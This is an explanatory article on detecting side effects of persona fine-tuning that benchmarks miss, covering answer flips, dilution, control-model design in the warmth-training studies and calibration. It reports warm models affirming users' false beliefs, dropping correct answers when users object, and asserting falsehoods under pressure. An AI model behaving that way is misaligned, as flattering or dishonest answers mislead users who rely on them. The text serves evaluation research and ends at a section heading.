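# Detecting side effects of persona fine-tuning that capability benchmarks miss

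## Persona fine-tuning and why benchmark scores can stay flat

Persona fine-tuning is further training that changes a language model's manner or character, such as how warm, funny or blunt it sounds. Developers apply it to a model that already answers questions and follows instructions, and intend it to leave the model's knowledge and skills unchanged. Lambert reports in the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* that Anthropic added a character stage to the training of its Claude 3 models in 2024, and that most such work has stayed inside the large laboratories.

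To check for damage, a developer can compare checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before and after persona training. The comparison usually relies on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that measure what a model can do. For example, MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Equal scores may mean that only the model's manner has changed, but scores can also stay equal after several kinds of real deterioration, in large part because of simple arithmetic.

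### How developers train a persona in

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects answers in the desired manner and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 answers. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in a warmer tone while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. Because the rewrites were meant to preserve the facts, any later rise in factual errors would be an unintended side effect.

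For the four models with public weights they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is much cheaper than updating every weight. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Ibrahim and colleagues chose a rank of 8, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of the full 16.8 million. The correction is small, but it applies to every input, including those where tone doesn't matter.

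Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the starting checkpoint and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting checkpoint. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model near that checkpoint.

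In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) combined both methods in the first open implementation of character training. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as a promise to find levity in serious topics. Training then ran in two stages. In the distillation stage, a larger teacher model received the constitution as an instruction and answered prompts in character, while the student model answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, so it learned to behave as if it had been given the constitution.

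In the second stage, the student generated its own training data. It answered ten reflective prompts (one asked for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself) 1,000 times each and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts filled in details that the constitution had left out. For example, a Llama model with the "nonchalant" persona reinterpreted its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Both stages used rank-64 LoRA. The team repeated the procedure on three small models and released all of them, so later studies of side effects often start from these checkpoints.

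Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish persona fine-tuning from role-play, in which a model takes on the identity of a particular person or an explicit role such as tutor or therapist. After persona fine-tuning, by their definition, the model still presents itself as an AI assistant and only its way of communicating has changed. A system prompt, the block of instructions that a developer places before a conversation, can produce a similar manner, but it doesn't change the weights, and deleting it restores the old behaviour.

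A trained persona also holds up better than a prompted one. Maiya and colleagues took 500 prompts, added instructions to drop any act, and used a classifier to identify the persona behind each reply. Prompted personas often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while trained ones mostly persisted. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous manuscript, compared the same 11 personas in trained and prompted form and found different side effects. So a developer cannot test a prompted model and assume that the results hold for a trained one.

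A persona can also spread beyond the context it was trained for. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a growing habit of goblin metaphors to a reward for its "Nerdy" personality. It had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that prompt. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that such spread is fairly regular. Across many training runs, the more often a persona appeared inside its training domain, the more often it appeared outside it. After a probit transformation of both rates, this relationship roughly followed a single line, which Qwen and Llama models shared. A lower learning rate or shorter training reduced the spread mainly by weakening the persona. Fine-tuning only the later layers reduced the spread while keeping the persona strong in its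 domain, at least for unsafe behaviour.

### What can change besides the manner

Truthfulness is the first concern. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark built around common human misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful, so the benchmark also scores informativeness. Honesty is a separate notion, which *Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021) defines as avoiding asserting what one does not believe, so an honest system can still be wrong.

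Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, as when a model accepts that London is the capital of France because the user thinks so. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and under-refusal means complying with harmful ones. A response's wording can obscure whether the model refused or complied, so the human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had to label any response that did not provide the requested information as a refusal.

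All of these concern what a model tends to do, which is a different question from what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. The standard model of a capability gives the probability of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

with $\theta$ the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the steepness of the curve. More ability never hurts. For a tendency (they say "propensity") they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model misses it and so does an overcautious one, even if both can do the multiplication. Warmth would fit this shape too,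 since an assistant with too much of it might stop contradicting people who are wrong.

In *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), further training on legal data raised an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) by 0.4% and its instruction-following score by 0.7%. But multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% and the verbosity measure by 4.3%. The model was trained for a profession rather than a persona, and multilingual robustness is arguably a skill. Still, a developer who looked only at the first two scores would have seen a small improvement.

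### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose a model answers 1,000 benchmark questions before and after persona fine-tuning and gets 800 right both times.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The score is 80% both before and after fine-tuning, but 140 answers (14%) have changed, 70 from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right. The newly correct answers don't help a user who relied on one that is now wrong.

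Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced this count in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, calling it "flips". They compared full-precision models with compressed versions that store the weights in fewer bits. Across seven benchmarks and six compression schemes, accuracy moved by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped under all but the gentlest scheme. The 14% in the table is therefore plausible, though at the high end of what they saw. The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

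Gains and losses balance because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. This offsets the fact that a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain the difference by the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances overturn wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. When a wrong answer does change, it becomes correct somewhat more than a third of the time.

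That account assumes something close to random noise. Persona training pushes a model in a chosen direction, so its gains and losses may not necessarily balance. There is evidence, though, that gains and losses can offset each other after training too. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) briefly trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and retested it on four unrelated benchmarks. After training, 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, for a net change of +0.05 points. Preference training, which is closer to how developers instil a persona, also causes such losses. *FlipGuard* (2024) found that models failed some questions they had handled well before preference training, even though their overall agreement with human preferences improved.

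Some flips are only luck. A model that guesses may guess right one time and wrong the next. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by subtracting the share of right-to-wrong changes that guessing alone would produce:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{after}})$$

where $\bar a$ is accuracy and $k$ the number of options. With 80% accuracy and four options this comes to 1.3%, so about 13 of the 70 lost answers could be luck and 57 would remain. The formula assumes that the two checkpoints guess independently. A fine-tuned model probably inherits many of its predecessor's guesses, in which case the correction removes too much.

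Changes can also cancel out when scores are averaged across benchmarks. Maiya and colleagues tested their "loving" version of Qwen 2.5 7B on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to 47.4, while WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, rose from 59.5 to 70.0 and the other three barely moved. The average rose by a point. Maiya and colleagues describe only their deliberately malicious persona as causing notable changes, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA. But the loving persona left Llama's TruthfulQA score almost unchanged and raised Gemma's, so Qwen's drop should not be taken as a general effect.

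### Dilution

Even if a change goes entirely in one direction, it can barely move the overall score if it affects only a few questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions contain a user's false belief, and persona training raises the error rate on those questions by 30 percentage points. The model then gets nine more answers wrong, and its overall score falls by 0.9 points. In general, the overall score changes by the share of affected questions times the change among them, here 0.03 × 30. Maiya and colleagues report standard errors above 3 points for MMLU, so a drop of 0.9 points would not stand out.

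A share of 3% is realistic. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. A second language model, acting as judge, found a difference in harmful advice on only 3.4% of 500 ordinary user prompts. In every one of those cases, the fine-tuned model gave the more harmful advice. An average over all 500 prompts would have made this serious and consistent fault look negligible.

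Scoring the affected questions separately prevents this dilution, but it works only if the benchmark contains those questions and somebody suspects which ones they are.

### Situations that the test never creates

Most capability benchmarks don't test how a model responds to a user who is sad, holds a mistaken belief or insists that its first answer was wrong. An MMLU item, for example, contains only a question and four options. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a user objects to an answer. Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, dropping a stated answer under objection was largely absent before post-training and present in every checkpoint after it. A test that ends with the first answer cannot detect this behavior, however many questions it includes.

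Benchmarks often score a model without having it write an answer. Maiya and colleagues scored all five of their benchmarks by log-likelihood, which means the testing software computes the probability the model assigns to each listed option and counts the most probable one as its answer. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it leaves out the text a model writes for a person, which is what persona fine-tuning changes. Even the loving model's drop on TruthfulQA is therefore indirect evidence about what it would tell a user.

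Most benchmarks also miss changes in a model's confidence. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so a model that has become more confident in its wrong answers does not score lower.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the warm models made more factual errors even on questions without emotional content, while MMLU and GSM8K scores held steady for all but the smallest model. The benchmarks' lack of emotional content therefore cannot fully explain the flat scores. Neither can the multiple-choice format, since GSM8K requires written solutions. The researchers leave open which features of a task bring out the errors.

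Some remedies take much more work than others. Counting flips requires only the question-by-question records of benchmark runs that the developer has already paid for. Testing a situation that the benchmarks leave out requires a new test, and someone has to think of the situation first, which nobody at OpenAI would have done for goblins. Other methods search for differences without a prior guess, or look inside the model, but they have their own expenses and blind spots.

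## Experiments on truthfulness before and after warmth training

Comparing a model before and after persona fine-tuning shows how much its behaviour changed, but not why. A careful test therefore also trains a control model the same way but without the persona, to measure how much of the change would have come from any training of the same kind.

Two groups have run such tests on warmth, and they disagree about what caused the losses they found. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth itself makes models less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute most of the losses to the training conversations. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups trained different control models.

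### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models: Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They split the 1,617 training conversations equally among six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, coding, advice and refusals, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm in only one kind of task.

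They tracked warmth with a score from GPT-2, a small, older language model. The score is high when a text is more probable after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". The score rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the checkpoints from the end of the second pass. Human raters also found these models warmer. This check matters because Shi and colleagues later found that the GPT-2 score matched people's judgements of empathy in only 31% of paired comparisons. The score did worst when the less empathetic reply was also much shorter.

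Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), and on all 125 questions about conspiracy theories from the disinformation part of MASK, an honesty benchmark. They reworded the medical cases as questions about a relative, with phrases such as "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in free text.

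In the preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o graded the answers. It counted an answer as correct if any part matched the right answer, and as wrong only if it matched a listed wrong answer or contradicted the right one. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with two human raters 90% and 86% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 96% of the time. Errors at this rate could produce a false difference between the warm and original models if GPT-4o misgrades warm prose more often than plain prose. The preprint reports agreement only for warm and original answers together, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

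The researchers also varied what the user said besides the question. They wrote five sentences for each of eight situations: a happy, sad or angry user, a user who feels close to the model, looks up to it or treats it as a tool, and high or low stakes. One sentence for the sad user was "I'm feeling down about everything lately." In half of the conditions, the user also stated a false belief about the answer. Including the plain questions, there were 18 conditions and about 440,000 graded answers.

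On plain questions, the warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. For an overall figure, Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression model:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{wrong}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{warm} + \beta_{\text{question set}} + \beta_{\text{model}}$$

Here "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original one. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was 0.427, so warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. A model that was wrong 20% of the time before the training would be wrong about 28% of the time after it. Averaged over the data, the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points.

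In their short summary of the work, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of the common hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models identify it as a hoax, but a warm model may reply that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

Emotional sentences widened the gap between warm and original models to 8.87 points. Sadness had the largest effect, at 11.9 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. Sentences about the stakes left the gap at 7.42 points. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, which is surprising if one expects warm models to be most sycophantic toward users who admire them.

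When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message also expressed an emotion. According to the preprint, the gap was already 7.6 points, averaged over all the cues, when the user stated no belief. Extra sycophancy therefore accounts for only 3.4 of the 11 points. The widely repeated finding that warm models are "about 40% more likely" to affirm false beliefs seems to also include the errors they add when nobody suggests a wrong answer.

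### Where the range of 10 to 30 points comes from

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages above are all near or below the bottom of that range. The preprint's results for each model explain most of the discrepancy. The table shows the rise in errors in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets, and the change in two benchmark scores.

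| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 | −8.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 | −2.1 | +0.8 |

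Only Qwen comes close to 30 points, and only when a sad user also states a false belief. These figures average over four question sets, so the figure for a single set may be higher. GPT-4o, the one commercial product in the study, stays below 10 points in every column. The range therefore reflects the worse conditions and the more susceptible models, and 7.43 points is a better summary for an ordinary question.

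The average for sadness also combines opposite effects. Sadness widened the gap in both Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. With only five models, it's hard to predict which effect another model would show.

In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The size of the drop depends on whether it is measured in percent or percentage points. For example, Qwen's accuracy with a sad and mistaken user fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36%.

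### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

The first tests measured capabilities, and MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed mostly flat after warmth training. The main exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o's loss of 2.1 points was probably real too, since the 95% confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusal rates changed by less than two points in every model.

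The results for individual models in the table above are stronger evidence than the flat averages against lost knowledge as the cause of the errors. If lost knowledge were the cause, models with larger drops on MMLU would show larger increases in errors. Llama 8B lost the most on MMLU but made almost no additional errors on plain questions, while Mistral-Small's errors rose by 15 points with no change in its MMLU score.

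Answer length was another possible explanation for the increase in errors, but it accounts for only about half a point. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original ones 877, and a longer answer has more chances to include something the judge accepts. However, each additional 100 characters was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors. With length included in the regression model, warmth still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

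As a third check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained control versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the answers in a "cold" style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original checkpoints. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The warm and cold versions of Qwen and Llama had identical training settings. The cold version of GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate multiplier to train stably (0.1 instead of 0.25), which makes that comparison weaker.

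Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt, without fine-tuning the models. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. In the preprint, Qwen 32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions, and its accuracy barely changed when the user stated a false belief.

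Another possible explanation for the higher error rates is that the researchers dropped refusals before computing them, except on the conspiracy questions. The original Llama 70B refused 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50, so nearly 600 more of the warm model's answers were graded. Even if all of these were wrong, they would add at most about 4 points to its medical error rate. The two versions of GPT-4o refused almost equally often (40 and 35 times), and the warm version still made more errors.

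### Training on the original answers

Shi and colleagues object that a cold control is not neutral. They recommend training on the original answers, with the tone unchanged, to measure the effect of the conversations themselves.

They drew 15,870 conversations from ShareGPT, the public collection that Ibrahim and colleagues used, and prepared three versions. One kept the original answers, one made every answer warm, and an "adaptive" one matched the tone to the request, for example by being firm about a user's mistake and warm about a personal problem. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table gives the change from the starting checkpoint, in percentage points, after training on the original answers and on the warm ones.

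| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Llama 3.1 8B, warm | Qwen3 8B, original | Qwen3 8B, warm | DeepSeek-R1 8B, original | DeepSeek-R1 8B, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MASK honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

In 10 of these 15 comparisons, the model trained on the original answers did as badly as the warm one or worse. If only the warm models had been tested, warmth would have seemed to cause a 9-point fall in Llama's TruthfulQA score, but training on the same conversations with their original answers caused the same fall. Shi and colleagues attribute such losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test. ShareGPT consists largely of long, multi-turn chats, while the tests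 use short, self-contained questions.

In the remaining five comparisons, the models trained on warm answers did worse than those trained on the original answers. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen3 each lost 4 points more with warm answers than with the original ones. That is close to the 4.9 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found on the same question set, but a 4-point gap on 500 questions could easily be chance.

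Here, GSM8K scores fell by 14 points in Llama and 27 in DeepSeek-R1 after training on the original answers, so a developer running that benchmark would have noticed the damage. Part of the drop may have occurred because Shi and colleagues told models to return only a number in a structured format, which left little room to work through the problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% on GSM8K before any training, against 77% in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, where models wrote out their reasoning. Fine-tuning may have reduced the model's ability to handle an awkward format as much as its ability to do arithmetic.

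Other persona training has lowered benchmark scores too. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models toward traits such as openness and conscientiousness. Fine-tuning matched the intended personality most closely but degraded task performance, while prompting degraded it only slightly. Benchmark scores therefore often stay flat after persona training, but a developer can't count on them either to stay flat or to change when something else has gone wrong.

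If mismatched data causes the losses, better-matched data should prevent them. Shi and colleagues tested this with 4,803 examples, most of them from the training portions of datasets in their own test suite. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one in a warm tone throughout and the other in a tone suited to each source. Most losses shrank. With the warm set, GSM8K scores fell by 1 point in Llama, 4 in Qwen3 and not at all in DeepSeek-R1, and TruthfulQA scores fell by at most 2 points.

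MASK honesty was the exception, falling in all three warm models, by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek-R1. The version of MASK used here checks whether a model asserts something it doesn't believe when a prompt pressures it to, for example by calling for an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax. The matched data had no neutral version, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall comes from warmth.

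It also can't separate the effect of matching from the effects of two other changes. The matched dataset was less than a third of the size, so the models had less training and less opportunity to drift. Training on GSM8K's training questions may also raise a GSM8K score enough to hide some damage.

### What each control model rules out

It helps to write the argument down. Suppose that effects on accuracy simply add up. Let $c$ be the effect of training on these conversations whatever their tone, $w$ the further effect of a warm tone and $k$ the further effect of a cold one. Then the changes from the starting checkpoint are

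$$\Delta_{\text{original}} = c,\qquad \Delta_{\text{warm}} = c + w,\qquad \Delta_{\text{cold}} = c + k$$

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the warm and cold changes, which differ by $w-k$. Shi and colleagues measured the original and warm changes, which differ by $w$, the quantity of interest.

On plain questions, Qwen 32B's accuracy changed by −9.7 points after warm training and −1.2 after cold training, so $w-k$ is −8.5. If a cold tone has no effect, warmth lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and the conversations lowered it by 1.2. If warmth is harmless, the conversations lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and the cold tone raised it by 8.5. Llama 70B's accuracy changed by −4.8 points after warm training and +7.1 after cold training, so if warmth is harmless there too, a cold tone would have to add 11.9 points.

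A cold tone seems unlikely to have that large an effect, and in Qwen it would have to offset the damage from the conversations almost exactly. But Llama 70B's gain of 7.1 points shows that the cold control wasn't neutral, so either the cold style or the conversations improved the model. If the style did, comparing warm with cold exaggerates the harm of warmth. If the conversations did, warmth did more harm than the comparison with the original checkpoint suggests.

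The cold control helps test whether factual mistakes in the training data made the warm models less accurate. According to the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced mistakes while making the answers warmer, most of them would have carried over into the cold data. Since the cold models stayed accurate, such mistakes are an unlikely cause. Shi and colleagues' control can't rule this out, because its answers were never rewritten. Their warm answers differ from the originals in tone and in anything else rewriting changes, such as formatting or clarity. Improvements in these other features could mask harm from warmth.

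So Shi and colleagues asked the better question, but they did not repeat the original experiment with the missing control added. They trained on 15,870 conversations once, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 1,617 twice, so they used about five times as many conversations, counting repeats. They also doubled the learning rate and the rank of the LoRA correction. More training on mismatched data probably makes $c$ larger, which would make a modest $w$ hard to detect.

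The only model in both studies is Llama 3.1 8B. In the original experiment, it lost the most on MMLU and made almost no additional errors on plain questions, so it was the least informative of the five models for testing whether warmth causes those errors. Qwen 32B and Mistral-Small, whose errors increased most, have no control trained on the original answers.

The tests differed too. Ibrahim and colleagues had models write free answers to TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for both. A warm model writing a free answer can soften a correction until it's wrong, which it can't do when choosing from fixed options. On TriviaQA, Shi and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply could be marked wrong.

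The sycophancy test doesn't cover the original claim, because it uses opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, where agreeing with the user isn't a factual error. The starting checkpoints also sided with the user so often (96% of the time for Llama) that warmth training could hardly have raised the rate.

### Evidence from tone, prompts and emotional cues

Some of Shi and colleagues' results suggest that tone affects honesty. In both of their datasets, the warm and adaptive versions contain the same user messages and differ in the tone of the answers. Across the two datasets and three models, the warm model was less honest on MASK than the adaptive one in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. With 125 questions, the smallest differences mean little on their own, but the consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation. In the matched data, the warm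 models did at least as well as the adaptive ones on TruthfulQA and MedQA, so the drop in honesty appeared when models were pressured to assert a falsehood but not on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

This fits poorly with the abstract, where Shi and colleagues write that warmth is "not the root cause". In the body of the paper, they more cautiously attribute the losses to both the mismatch and the tone.

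Prompting a model to be warm involves no training, so arguments about training data can't explain away the results. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the warm system prompt from the original study, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58% and its MedQA score from 55% to 43%. GPT-4o-mini's TruthfulQA score fell by only a point. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because the baseline prompt told the models to focus on accuracy and the warm one didn't. Both models scored higher on TruthfulQA than at baseline when a different prompt asked for warmth but put accuracy first. Warmth can therefore make a model less truthful but doesn't have to, and explicitly prioritising accuracy seems to help a good deal.

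Shi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA stayed level, while TriviaQA and MASK honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. This resembles the original finding in that factual recall fell while a benchmark stayed flat. But the result comes from a single training run, and they call it preliminary.

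Adding a sad remark widened the gap in three of the five original models, which also counts against the mismatch explanation. If the trouble were that chat data prepares a model badly for quiz questions, a personal remark should help, because it makes the question look more like chat. Qwen 32B showed no such weakness after cold training on the same conversations, and its accuracy with a sad user was within a point of the original checkpoint's.

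To study emotion more broadly, Shi and colleagues built EmoFact, a benchmark that places an emotional sentence before or after an ordinary test question. Each of its 1,664 questions, drawn from ten datasets, has a sad, angry, happy and desperate version in both positions, for 13,312 emotional variants. The question stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the added sentence or from randomness in the model's answers.

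The results don't show that warm models are especially vulnerable to emotional sentences. These sentences lowered Llama's TriviaQA score by 4 points before warmth training and 5 points after. For DeepSeek-R1, the drops were 4 points before and 1 point after. Medical reasoning scores fell most for Llama before warmth training, from 43% to 29%, in part because the model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. After warmth training, its score fell by only 4 points. Honesty on MASK improved with emotional sentences in every model tested.

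EmoFact therefore doesn't confirm that warmth training makes a model more vulnerable to emotional users, though it isn't a close repetition of the original test. Shi and colleagues ran it on the starting checkpoints and on the models with task-matched training, which had suffered little damage. They did not run it on the ShareGPT models, which include both a warm version and a control trained on the original answers. EmoFact's emotional variants also don't add a false belief, and the combination of emotion and a false belief produced the largest losses in Qwen 32B.

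### An experiment that would decide it

Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with the same conversations, models and questions. The closest independent evidence on a similar persona is mixed. Maiya and colleagues' "loving" training lowered the TruthfulQA score of one of three models.

The missing control is to fine-tune Qwen 32B, Mistral-Small and Llama 70B on the original answers to the 1,617 conversations, using the same settings. Ibrahim and colleagues already have those answers, so training would take little work. Most of the work would be collecting and grading enough answers from the resulting models. If these models make as many errors as the warm ones, the conversations caused the extra errors, and if they stay as accurate as the starting checkpoints, the warmth did. An error rate in between would show how much each contributed, and several training runs per version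 would show whether that split is stable.

Two further versions would settle the remaining doubts. In one, GPT-4o would rephrase each answer without changing its tone, which would separate the effect of warmth from that of rewriting. In the other, each starting checkpoint would write its own answers to the conversations, and GPT-4o would then make them warmer. The facts and habits in that data would come from the model itself, so little besides the tone would be mismatched. All versions should be tested with the sad and mistaken users as well as the plain questions, in both free text and multiple choice, because the two groups' results differ most where they used different tests.

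How a developer should fix a warm model that gets more facts wrong depends on whether the training conversations or the warmth itself caused the errors. The developer can keep the persona and replace the data if the conversations are the cause. If warmth is the cause, cleaner data won't be enough, and the training examples will have to show the model how to contradict someone kindly.

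## Measuring calibration before and after training

The warmth experiments counted wrong answers, but the harm from a wrong answer also depends on how sure the model sounds, since a user who notices doubt can check. Developers rarely publish figures that would reveal a change in calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration scores.

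### Three kinds of confidence

When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a tester can measure its confidence from the probabilities it gives "Canberra" and "Sydney". The tester can also ask the model how sure it is and record the percentage it writes, or look at the wording of its answer, such as "I think it's Canberra" or "It's definitely Canberra".

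The model writes the percentage and the hedging words as text, so training that changes its writing can change them directly. If the training answers never contain "I think" or "probably", the model will use these phrases less, but the relative odds it assigns to Canberra and Sydney may not change.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 82.2% both times, and its probabilities over the answer options were about as concentrated as before. But the average confidence it stated rose from 49% to 90%.

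Style can affect token probabilities too. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) measured confidence by the probability of a whole statement and found that inserting "possibly" or "certainly" shifted the result. In two instruction-tuned Gemma models, "certainly" even reduced overconfidence. A tester should therefore use only the probability of the answer, not that of the warm sentence around it.

Multiple-choice tests can hide a model's failure to keep to the answer format. Testers usually rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 1. A model that tends to open with "Great question!" may leave little probability on the four letters, and the rescaled values don't show this. Recording the total before rescaling would reveal it. Cheung and Yang (2026) avoided multiple-choice safety tests in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* because warmth training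 makes models worse at keeping to the format.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

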